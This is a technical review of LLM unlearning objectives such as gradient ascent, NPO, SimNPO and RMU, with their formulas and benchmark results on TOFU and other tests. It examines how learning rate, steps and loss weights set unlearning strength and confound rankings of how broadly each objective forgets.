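# Unlearning strength and hyperparameter tuning in comparisons of how far unlearning objectives generalize

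## What is compared when unlearning objectives are ranked by generalization

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Large language models memorise some of their training text, including private details, copyrighted passages and information that could help someone build a weapon. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data, but this is difficult once the data has influenced a model's weights. Retraining the model from scratch without the offending text would work, but it costs far too much to repeat for each request, so most research looks for a cheaper way to correct the finished model.

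Unlearning is usually a short extra round of training on two sets of examples: a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, whose content it should keep. The unlearning objective is the loss function for this training, a number computed from the model's predictions that training lowers by adjusting the weights. Researchers have proposed many such objectives and often rank them by generalization, meaning how well the forgetting carries over to questions that the extra training never used. An objective may rank high because of how strongly researchers applied it rather than because it is a better loss function.

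### Forgetting the words and forgetting the fact

The easiest test of unlearning is to ask the model the forget-set questions word for word and measure how much worse it now answers them. This drop, called direct forgetting, is a poor guide to whether the knowledge is gone, because the model was trained to unlearn on those exact questions and could pass by changing only its answers to them.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) raised this worry in *TOFU*, which introduced the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a benchmark used in many of the comparisons in this field. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. A model is first trained on these 4,000 pairs, its only source of knowledge about the invented authors. It must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and remember the rest. Questions about real authors and general world knowledge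 test whether unlearning also damages what the model knows beyond the invented authors.

TOFU also includes reworded answers. For example, one question asks which genre the invented novelist Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The training answer is a full sentence naming historical fiction. A second version states the same fact in different words, and a third keeps the new wording but replaces historical fiction with romance. TOFU compares the probability the model gives to the reworded true answer with the average probability it gives to five false ones. This comparison detects a model that has only stopped reciting the original sentence, because such a model will still favour the true answer.

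These rewordings change the answer but not the question. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) object that TOFU's tests reuse the training questions, which can inflate the scores, and they evaluate on paraphrased questions instead. They also cite work by Jai Doshi and Asa Cooper Stickland in which simple paraphrasing of the input could raise an "unlearned" model's score tenfold.

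Breadth of forgetting is how far the forgetting extends to rewordings, other formats and unseen examples of the same knowledge. A probe is any test question or format that measures breadth and was not used in the unlearning. For example, the benchmark in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a fact about the Challenger disaster. Suppose the forget set includes a question about how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reworded question might be "How long had Challenger been flying when it disintegrated?" A changed format might be a sentence with a blank for the number. For an unseen example, Peleg and colleagues ask how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred, so the model must first work out which disaster that was.

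Each probe score needs to be compared with the model's score on the same probe before unlearning. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, measure recall by extraction strength, which depends on how much of the start of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly. If it must be given the first 5 tokens (word fragments) of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75. Before unlearning, their Llama-2-7B model scored 0.77 on the exact text of TOFU's 5% forget set and 0.41 on the reworded text. A score of 0.3 after unlearning would therefore be a drop of 0.47 on the exact text but only 0.11 on the reworded text.

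### The objectives

The formulas share some notation. A question $x$ has a recorded answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens. The model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood before unlearning. $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over a set. The ordinary training loss is

$$L(D;\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

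which is low when the model finds the recorded answers probable.

Gradient ascent turns this loss upside down on the forget set:

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}=-L(D_f;\theta).$$

Minimizing the negative of a loss means maximizing the loss, so training pushes down the probability of the recorded answers. No term protects anything else. Gradient difference (GD, or GradDiff) adds one:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}}=-L(D_f;\theta)+\lambda\,L(D_r;\theta).$$

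The second term is ordinary training on the retain set, and the weight $\lambda$ fixes how much it counts against the first. Ascent with a KL penalty protects the retain set differently:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}=-L(D_f;\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Here it penalizes the model for departing, at each token, from its own earlier predictions on retain examples, whether or not those predictions were right. Maini and colleagues weighted the two terms equally in both gradient difference and the KL version. After a search, Wang and colleagues recommend $\lambda=2$ for gradient difference and $\lambda=10$ for the KL version.

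Negative preference optimization, or NPO, comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, who adapted a method for training models on human preferences and kept only its negative half:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The fraction is the answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start of unlearning. As the answer becomes less probable, the NPO loss approaches zero and its gradient shrinks, whereas the gradient-ascent loss has no lower bound. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the gradient starts to shrink. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient of NPO becomes that of gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

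SimNPO, a later simplification, drops the comparison with the starting model and corrects for the length of the answer:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\gamma}\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\big)\Big].$$

Its loss depends on the answer's probability per token, so a long answer does not count as forgotten just because long strings are improbable. The constant $\gamma$ is an adjustable margin, often set to zero. Neither formula includes the retain set. Researchers often but not always add $\lambda L(D_r;\theta)$, so the same name can refer to rather different training runs.

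Training on "I don't know" answers involves no ascent at all:

$$L_{\mathrm{IDK}}=L(D_r;\theta)+L(D_f^{\mathrm{idk}};\theta).$$

$D_f^{\mathrm{idk}}$ contains the forget-set questions with each answer replaced by a refusal, so training on it only teaches the model a new reply. Maini and colleagues wrote 100 variants of the refusal.

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) leaves the answers aside and works on activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. With $h_\theta$ for the activations at one chosen layer and $h_0$ for those of the starting model, averaged over the tokens of a text,

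$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\,\|h_\theta-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\,\|h_\theta-h_0\|^2.$$

The vector $u$ points in a random direction that stays fixed during training, and $c$ sets its length. The first term pushes the activations on forget texts towards this vector, while the second keeps the activations on retain texts close to their original values. The layer and $c$ are hyperparameters. Wang and colleagues chose layer 9 with $c=4$ for the small model Phi-1.5, and layer 21 with $c=2$ for Llama-2-7B.

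### Two causes in one ranking

Unlearning strength is how far a run moves the model from its starting point. None of these formulas determines it alone, because it depends jointly on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the number of steps, the loss weights such as $\lambda$, and constants such as $\beta$ and $c$. Utility loss is the resulting drop in performance on knowledge and abilities the model should have kept.

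A stronger unlearning run tends to cause both broader forgetting and greater utility loss, and default settings give different objectives different strengths. If objective A beats objective B on reworded questions, A's formula may spread forgetting further, or A's run may have been stronger. A raw ranking confounds these two effects. Using the same learning rate and number of steps for every objective does not separate them, because the same settings may change the model more under one loss than another.

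An experiment by Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) shows how unequal unlearning strengths can be. Their paper, *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, studies unlearning in LLM agents, which are language models with a memory store and tools such as web search. As a baseline, they unlearned 5% of TOFU from two models and tested each model without memory or tools. They scored the answers by F1, the percentage overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer.

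| Objective | Llama-3.1-8B, forget set | Llama-3.1-8B, retain set | Qwen3-8B, forget set | Qwen3-8B, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Gradient difference | 43.5 | 48.7 | 20.9 | 32.0 |
| NPO | 27.0 | 34.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 47.9 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 19.1 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient difference lowered the forget-set score by 6.3 points and the retain-set score by 1.5, while NPO lowered them by 22.9 and 15.8. Chance does not explain the difference in forgetting, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two forget-set drops are 4.7 to 7.8 and 20.6 to 25.2. NPO therefore removed more than three times as much but did about ten times the damage to the retain set. Lin and colleagues call the balance of gradient difference favourable, which is fair in a limited sense, though a fall from 49.8 to 43.5 on the forget set would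 do little to reassure a person who wanted their data deleted. These results do not settle which objective is better, because the comparison includes no run in which NPO stopped after a forget-set drop of 6.3 points or gradient difference continued to 22.9.

The settings also differed. Lin and colleagues ran gradient difference for five epochs (passes through the forget set) with a retain term, and NPO for ten epochs without one, both at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The longer training and missing retain term could by themselves produce much of the gap. The published recipe gives one set of values per objective, and with those values the KL version forgot the least of the three on Llama and the most on Qwen3-8B. Unlearning strength therefore depends on the model even when the objective and settings are fixed.

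All of these scores come from TOFU's questions in their original wording, so they measure direct forgetting and utility loss but not whether forgetting extends to other kinds of question. Peleg and colleagues tested this in an experiment where the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearned 25 facts about the Challenger disaster from direct questions only. They then tested it with paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank sentences, indirect questions and reversed questions, which state the fact and ask for the event. A fact counted as forgotten only if no question recovered it. After NPO, direct questions still recovered 16% of the facts, and the full set of questions recovered 96%. The figures were 4% and 100% after RMU, and 0% and 16% after gradient difference.

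Gradient difference therefore has by far the greatest breadth of the three, but it also did by far the most harm. Accuracy on material that the model should have kept fell from 51.1% before unlearning to 46.9% with RMU, 40.8% with NPO and 23.8% with gradient difference. A model too damaged to answer anything fails every probe, so if breadth were the only measure, its unlearning would appear to generalize perfectly. Wang and colleagues found the extreme case on TOFU, where untreated gradient ascent drove extraction strength almost to zero on both forget and retain data and left the model useless. They describe this as excessive unlearning, and they describe NPO's unlearning as insufficient, since its scores on the forget set stayed well above zero.

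*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) takes the larger measured effect of gradient ascent on TOFU as a sign that it is more capable than NPO of removing the targeted data. The difference may come from the loss functions, but applying gradient ascent more strongly than NPO could also produce it.

### An invented example

The following figures are made up to show the arithmetic. Objectives A and B are each run at their default settings, then A is run again and stopped early, when its utility loss equals B's. All entries except those in the last column are percentage points of accuracy lost.

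| Run (invented) | Original questions | Reworded questions | Utility loss | Reworded loss as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, default | 45 | 36 | 12 | 80% |
| B, default | 30 | 20 | 4 | 67% |
| A, eased back | 32 | 22 | 4 | 69% |

At the defaults, A leads B by 16 points on reworded questions. Eased back to B's utility loss, it leads by 2. Write $b_A(u)$ for the breadth that A reaches at utility loss $u$, and the original lead splits into two parts:

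$$\underbrace{b_A(12)-b_B(4)}_{16}=\underbrace{b_A(4)-b_B(4)}_{2}+\underbrace{b_A(12)-b_A(4)}_{14}.$$

The objectives differ by 2 points at equal utility loss. A gained the other 14 points by unlearning more strongly, and B might have gained a similar amount with the same utility loss. A comparison that sets each objective to the same utility loss is called a matched-utility comparison.

Dividing the loss on reworded questions by the loss on the original ones does not cancel out strength in this example. A's ratio falls from 80% to 69% when A is weakened, because breadth grows faster than direct forgetting as strength increases. The size of an objective's matched lead can also depend on the utility loss at which the objectives are compared. If the experimenter had instead strengthened B to a utility loss of 12, and B had then reached 30 points on reworded questions, the matched lead would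 be 6 points and the part due to strength would be 10.

Matching objectives on utility loss removes differences in unlearning strength, but it does not make up for a poor choice of the other settings. An objective can reach the same utility loss with a small retain weight and few steps or with a large weight and many steps, and the two may not generalize equally far. If A's result is the best of fifty combinations while B ran with the values from its original paper, the remaining 2-point gap may come from A's extra tuning rather than from a better objective.

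### A strong claim and a moderate one

Doubts about the published rankings rest on either a strong claim or a moderate one. The strong claim is that unlearning strength explains all of the reported gaps. At any given utility loss, every well-tuned objective would forget equally broadly, so a ranking of objectives would only rank their settings, and the 2 points in the invented example would shrink to zero. The moderate claim is that strength and tuning explain most of the reported gaps, but some real differences between objectives remain.

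The claims need different evidence. A single repeatable gap between two well-tuned objectives at equal utility loss would refute the strong claim, and the experiment by Peleg and colleagues contains a candidate. JensUn, an objective that steers the model towards a refusal while keeping its predictions on retain data close to the original ones, left 12% of the Challenger facts recoverable by the full battery, against 100% for RMU. Accuracy on material to be kept was nearly the same, at 45.7% for JensUn and 46.9% for RMU. A difference in strength, as measured by utility loss, can hardly explain the 88-point gap, although the experiment covered only one topic, 25 facts and one small model.

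The moderate claim is compatible with that result, because it concerns how much of the typical gap would vanish. Testing it takes many matched comparisons across objectives and benchmarks. Wang and colleagues come closest to stating it. They suspect that much of the field's apparent progress comes from objectives that unlearn too much or too little, and they report that careful tuning lets older variants of gradient ascent rival newer methods. But in their opening comparison of plain gradient ascent with NPO, they still judge NPO better after equalizing retention.

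## How learning rate, steps and loss weights set unlearning strength

At each step of an unlearning run, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction where the loss increases fastest, and moves the model's weights in the opposite direction. The objective determines the direction of the move, and the learning rate scales its size. The objective's constants and loss weights affect how long these moves keep lowering the probability of the forget-set answers.

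### Learning rate and number of steps

A higher learning rate causes more forgetting and more damage to other abilities, and both can go from slight to total within a narrow range of learning rates. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, measured this on two small mathematics models that they had trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a program confirms its final answer. The models had to forget how to solve three kinds of problem from MATH, a collection of competition questions, while keeping their ability on other MATH problems and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Each run took 50 steps of plain gradient ascent on all the weights, and the table gives the number of problems solved afterwards.

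| Model | Learning rate | Forget set (of 150) | Other MATH (of 200) | GSM8K (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | before unlearning | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 42 | 80 | 184 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| | 10⁻⁵ and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | before unlearning | 41 | 74 | 171 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 33 | 46 | 143 |
| | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 | 19 | 40 |
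| | 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 9 | 9 |

At the lowest learning rate, Qwen2.5-Math stopped solving three forget-set problems. At slightly more than twice that rate, it solved no forget-set problems and only 20 of the 456 problems it should have kept. Only one of the rates tried produced substantial forgetting without a collapse.

The same rate also affected the two models differently. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, Qwen3 lost fewer forget-set problems than Qwen2.5-Math (8 against 23) but more of the problems it should have kept (56 against 37). The suitable rate also depends on the data. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) cites an earlier finding that several objectives need markedly smaller learning rates on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, than on a question-answer dataset. It therefore does not carry over the TOFU rate, which would overshoot.

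More steps also make unlearning stronger, so stopping early weakens it. Each intermediate model is less strongly unlearned than the final one, so *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) evaluates each run every 25 steps instead of only at the end.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of epochs for ascent with a KL penalty. They report their sweeps after averaging the unlearned model's weights with the original model's until retention is back to about 90% of its starting level (95% for Phi-1.5). For Llama-2-7B and TOFU's 5% forget set, extraction strength on the exact forget text was 0.77 before unlearning, 0.58 after one epoch, 0.02 after two, 0.01 after three or four, and 0.10 after five. Part of the drop between one epoch and two comes from the warm-up, since the learning rate rose gradually from zero over the first epoch. The score presumably rose at five epochs because the longer run had done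 more damage, and undoing that damage brought back some of the forgotten text.

The same number of epochs takes more steps on a larger forget set. TOFU's 1%, 5% and 10% forget sets hold 40, 200 and 400 questions, so five epochs in batches of 16 take about 13, 63 and 125 updates. In the uncorrected NPO runs on Llama-2-7B, more updates did not do more damage. The retain score fell from 0.83 to 0.50 on the two smaller sets and to 0.69 on the largest. Step counts are a poor guide to unlearning strength across forget sets because each question still received five passes and the larger sets had more content to remove.

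A single objective can need very different settings on the same benchmark. *CE-U* (Yang, 2025) introduced a loss that trains the model towards its own predictions with the true token's probability set to zero. The Llama-2-7B results that Yang highlights used learning rates that differ by a factor of 20 and epoch counts that differ by a factor of 8: 5 epochs at 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the 1% set, 8 epochs at 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 5% set, and one epoch at 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the 10% set.

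### The weight of the retain loss

In gradient difference, raising the retain weight $\lambda$ weakens forgetting because the retain term makes up more of each step. In Wang and colleagues' sweep on the 1% forget set, Llama-2-7B scored 0.80 on the forget text before unlearning. The corrected score afterwards was 0.02 with $\lambda=4$, 0.18 with 10, 0.35 with 20, 0.57 with 50 and 0.73 with 100, where the model had barely unlearned anything.

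*Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) found that the effect runs in the same direction in models that take images as well as text. In its hardest setting, a very small $\lambda$ made the method behave much like plain ascent. A retain term can also prevent almost all of the forgetting. When Zhou and colleagues added one at a strength that preserved the other skills, Qwen2.5-Math still solved 44 forget-set problems, down from 45 before unlearning.

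Although $\lambda$ stays fixed during a run, the balance between the forget and retain losses changes. In gradient difference, the forget loss has no lower bound, and Wang and colleagues point out that its magnitude overshadows the retain loss after many steps. The retain loss therefore protects the retain set least late in a long run.

An objective whose forget loss has a floor may be less sensitive to this weight. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) train a model to forget everything outside one field, such as medicine, by pushing its predictions on its own generated text towards a uniform distribution. The forget loss reaches its minimum when the predictions are uniform. They report strong forgetting and steady retention over a wide range of weights. They still tuned the weight, choosing 0.6 for three of their models and 0.95 for the fourth. Their $\lambda$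 multiplies the forget loss and $1-\lambda$ multiplies the retain loss, so raising $\lambda$ strengthens unlearning. In the notation of gradient difference, these values correspond to retain weights of 0.67 and 0.05.

### How NPO slows down and gradient ascent does not

Gradient ascent produces the largest gradients on answers that the model already gives a low probability. For a single token, Yang calculates that the gradient on the true token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.01 when the model gives the token a 99% probability and 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 1%. Zhang and colleagues similarly find that, for a simple classifier, the gradient keeps a constant size on an example that the classifier already gets wrong, so each further step can move the output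 by the same amount. They conclude that gradient ascent can make a model drift from the original in proportion to the number of steps.

NPO has a built-in brake, which follows from its loss. For one forget example, let $r=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the answer's current probability divided by its original one. The loss on that example is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$. Since $\pi_0$ is fixed, $\nabla_\theta r=r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the chain rule gives

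$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^{\beta-1}}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta r=\underbrace{\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}}_{w}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The last factor is the gradient that ascent uses, except that ascent also divides it by the answer's length when it averages over tokens. NPO multiplies this gradient by $w$. At the start, $r=1$, so $w=1$ for any $\beta$. As the answer loses probability, $w$ shrinks, and it shrinks sooner when $\beta$ is larger.

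| $r$ | $w$ for $\beta=0.1$ | $w$ for $\beta=0.5$ | $w$ for $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The ratio $r$ covers the whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 50-token answer therefore reaches $r=0.01$ when each token's probability falls by only about 9% ($0.01^{1/50}\approx0.91$). If the average token goes from 0.90 to 0.82, NPO with $\beta=0.5$ has already lost four-fifths of its force, although the model would probably still reproduce much of the answer. In a 5-token answer, each token's probability must fall by 60% to reach the same $r$. NPO therefore weakens earlier on long answers than on short ones.

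*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) criticises this dependence on the original model. Every example starts with a weight of 1, however well the model had memorised it, so the weight does little to regulate the early part of the run, and some of NPO's updates go to examples that were already close to forgotten. The paper's objective, SimNPO, replaces $r$ with the answer's average probability per token, $\bar p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$. With the margin $\gamma$ at zero, the same derivation gives a weight of $2\bar p^{\beta}/(1+\bar p^{\beta})$, divided by the answer's length. At $\beta=2.5$, the weight before the division by length falls only from 0.87 to 0.76 when the average token probability drops from 0.90 to 0.82, and it doesn't reach 0.18 until the average is about 0.40. SimNPO therefore continues to unlearn a long answer for much longer than NPO does, and it starts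 with a low weight on answers that the model hardly knew.

Wang and colleagues observed both kinds of behaviour on Llama-2-7B with the 5% forget set. NPO's average weight fell close to zero soon after the first epoch, and the loss and extraction strength changed little after that. They compare the effect to early stopping. Under gradient ascent, extraction strength on the forget set quickly dropped to zero, but the loss kept changing, so later steps could still damage the rest of the model without lowering extraction strength any further.

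Their description of NPO's result as insufficient unlearning needs some qualification. In the uncorrected results, NPO cut the forget-set score from 0.77 to 0.09, removing nearly nine-tenths of the measured recall. It also did considerable harm, cutting the retain score from 0.83 to 0.50. Much of that harm probably occurred in the early steps, when NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent, because its weight starts at 1 and vanishes after about an epoch. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* likewise describes NPO as ascent with a changing weight, and finds that it preserves more of the model than ascent does.

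The effect of $\beta$ in experiments only partly follows the formula. With $\lambda=1$ on the 1% forget set, Wang and colleagues' corrected score for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.13 at $\beta=0.05$ to 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.29 at 2, as expected if a larger $\beta$ ends unlearning sooner. On the 10% set, the score no longer rose with $\beta$; it was 0.62 at $\beta=0.05$ and 0.54 at $\beta=10$. Because the correction equalizes retention, it may hide some of $\beta$'s effect on unlearning strength.

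### RMU's scale and layer

In RMU, a larger $c$ makes the target vector longer, which usually moves the activations further and makes the initial gradient larger. Setting $c=0$ still pulls the activations towards zero, so it does not turn unlearning off. The effect of a given $c$ also depends on how long the activations at the chosen layer already are. The choice of layer determines which weights the loss can change, because weights in later layers do not affect the activations at the chosen layer and so receive no gradient from the loss.

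Wang and colleagues tried seven values of $c$ at an early, a middle and a late layer, and neither setting controlled unlearning strength in a simple way. For Llama-2-7B and the 1% forget set, corrected scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.72 at the early layer, 0.41 to 0.51 at the middle one and 0.28 to 0.64 at the late one. They did not fall steadily as $c$ rose at any layer. With the 5% set, the middle layer gave the lowest scores. The runs may have been far too strong before correction, since RMU had reduced extraction strength to zero on both forget and retain text, for both models and all three forget sets. If every setting overshoots, the correction has to undo most of each run, and the corrected scores are then weak evidence about the effect of $c$.

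### What the optimizer does with the size of the loss

Doubling the loss doubles its gradient, which might seem to double the strength of the run. With the usual optimizers it has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues and Yang both use AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. Leaving out AdamW's small separate shrinkage of the weights, each update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

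Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, $\hat v_t$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ by ten, so the factor cancels. As long as the gradient keeps its direction, each weight moves by roughly $\eta$ per step, whatever the gradient's size. Gradient ascent can therefore keep taking full-sized steps after recall has reached zero.

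Scaling the whole loss by a constant hardly matters, but scaling one term changes the ratio of the forget gradient to the retain gradient, and so the direction of the step. Equal values of $\lambda$ are therefore misleading across objectives. Gradient difference averages the forget loss over tokens, whereas the standard NPO formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For a 50-token answer and the same retain loss, NPO's forget gradient is initially 50 times as large as that of gradient difference. SimNPO removes this factor by dividing by length, and NPO code that averages over tokens also removes it.

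NPO's weight still affects the size of updates after Adam's rescaling because the weight changes during the run. The average $\hat v_t$ changes slowly, so it still reflects the large early gradients after the current ones have become small. Suppose the gradient always points the same way, has size 1 for 20 steps and then drops to 0.02. With Adam's standard settings, the update 40 steps after the drop is about 6% of its early size. Without rescaling it would be 2%, so Adam weakens the slowdown from NPO's weight but does not remove it.

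If NPO includes a retain term, the retain loss gains relative weight as the forget gradient shrinks. At $r=0.01$ and $\beta=0.5$, the forget gradient has a weight of 0.18, so the retain loss has 5.5 times as much relative weight as at the start. Late in the run, NPO with a retain term is mostly ordinary training on the retain set, which may explain some of its good retention.

### Equal settings and equal effects

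Zhou and colleagues compared gradient ascent, NPO with $\beta=0.5$ and SimNPO with $\beta=2.5$ on Qwen2.5-Math at what they call "matched strength", meaning 50 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for each. They ran each objective twice, once updating all the weights and once using their own method, MAST, which updated only 96 of the 112 weight matrices in the attention layers and froze everything else. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, with gains as negative numbers.

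| Weights updated | Objective | Forget set | Other MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gradient ascent | 15.3 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| All | NPO | 14.7 | 11.5 | 7.8 |
| All | SimNPO | 16.7 | 11.5 | 6.3 |
| Restricted | Gradient ascent | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Restricted | NPO | 4.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Restricted | SimNPO | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

When all the weights could change, equal settings gave the different objectives about the same effect in this experiment. The model still solved 22 forget-set problems after ascent, 23 after NPO and 20 after SimNPO. But the effects differed greatly when the set of trainable weights changed. With the same objective, rate and number of steps, the model forgot almost three times as much after the full update as after the restricted one, and it lost 10 more points on the other MATH problems (95% confidence interval 4 to 16). The "matched strength" of Zhou and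 colleagues' runs therefore refers to their settings, and whether the effects matched has to be checked in the results.

NPO's closeness to ascent is somewhat surprising given its formula. The full ascent run lowered the average log-probability per token in the worked solutions by 0.143. Over a 100-token solution, that makes $r=e^{-14.3}$, and $w$ would be about 0.002, so an NPO run should have slowed down long before getting that far. But if the code averages over tokens, the ratio is $e^{-0.143}\approx0.87$ and $w$ is 0.96, which is almost the same as ascent. The paper gives no formula for its NPO loss, so token averaging is only a guess, but such an implementation detail can make two NPO runs with the same $\beta$ differ greatly in strength.

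When two methods share a learning rate, their ranking can depend on the rate chosen. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, RMU beats gradient ascent with a KL penalty at a rate of 10⁻⁵ but loses to it at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

### Measuring strength by its effects

If one cannot tell a run's strength from its settings, one has to measure how far the run moved the model. There are several ways to do this, and they can give conflicting results.

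The most literal measure of unlearning strength is the distance between the weights before and after unlearning, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) analyses hyperparameter tuning as a search through this space of weights. In Zhou and colleagues' ascent runs, the full update moved the weights 3.5 times as far as the restricted one (0.747 against 0.211). It caused 2.9 times as much forgetting, but its loss on the other MATH problems was 21 times as large. Distance also ignores which weights moved. When Zhou and colleagues updated only the 64 attention matrices that their method ranked lowest, with the same learning rate and number of steps, the model lost just one forget-set problem.

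KL divergence from the original model measures how much the model's predictions have changed. Zhang and colleagues tracked it on TOFU's questions about the real world and found that it rose quickly under gradient ascent, after which the model produced gibberish. The result depends on which text is used for the measurement. A run that affects only the targeted knowledge could have high divergence on the forget set and almost none on other text, while a run that damages the whole model would have high divergence on both.

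Direct forgetting is easy to measure, but recall scores cannot fall below zero, so two ascent runs can both have an extraction strength of 0 when one has gone much further than the other. The choice of score can also determine whether a model appears to have forgotten or improved. In Zhou and colleagues' full ascent run, the number of forget-set problems the model solved fell from 45 to 22, while the average probability per token of the correct final answer rose by a factor of about 2.7. That probability alone would suggest that the model now knew the answers better. Its written reasoning had deteriorated, so it less often reached an answer to which it still assigned a high probability.

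Utility loss has the same problem, because it depends on which abilities one tests. Zhou and colleagues also gave their models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The original model scored 38.1%, the model after restricted ascent 37.7% and the model after full ascent 37.6%. On the other MATH problems, scores had fallen by 0.5 points after restricted ascent and 10.5 points after full ascent. The two runs would count as equally strong in a comparison matched on MMLU.

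## Why stronger unlearning tends to forget more broadly

All of a language model's predictions depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one answer less probable also changes the probabilities of others. For a small update, calculus gives the approximate size of those changes. This approximation explains why stronger unlearning usually causes broader forgetting, and why two equally strong unlearning updates can still differ in how broadly the model forgets.

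### What one update does to other answers

Let $s_z(\theta)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the average log-probability per token of the answer in example $z$, and let $g_z=\nabla_\theta s_z$ be its gradient. One step of gradient ascent on a forget example $f$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta g_f$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $s_z$ is close to a straight line over that short distance, then

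$$s_z(\theta-\eta g_f)\approx s_z(\theta)-\eta\,(g_z\cdot g_f).$$

The dot product $g_z\cdot g_f$ measures the overlap of the two examples by multiplying their gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The overlap is large when both answers depend on the same weights in the same direction, and near zero when they depend on different weights. It is negative when lowering one answer raises the other. The overlap of $f$ with itself is the squared length of its gradient, so a small step always lowers the forget answer unless the gradient is zero.

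If the overlaps stay constant for $T$ steps, the log-probability of $z$ falls by $\eta T(g_z\cdot g_f)$. Compared with the fall for the forget example itself,

$$\frac{\Delta s_z}{\Delta s_f}\approx\frac{g_z\cdot g_f}{g_f\cdot g_f}.$$

The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far all the answers fall, but they cancel out of the relative sizes of the drops, which are determined by the model and the data.

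The objective can also change the proportions, because it determines which gradients make up the step. With a single forget example, NPO only rescales the gradient used in gradient ascent, so the two objectives differ only in strength. With many examples, NPO gives more weight to those that have lost the least probability, which changes the step's direction. A retain term, a refusal target or RMU's activation target changes the direction much more.

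*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) applies this approximation to whole batches, starting from the retain set. A step that improves performance on the retain set undoes some of the forgetting if the gradients of the retain and forget batches have a positive dot product, and adds to the forgetting if the dot product is negative. The dot product also determines the smallest drop in retain performance needed for a given amount of forgetting. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* also analyses objectives through their gradients, applying a measure called the G-effect across examples, steps and layers.

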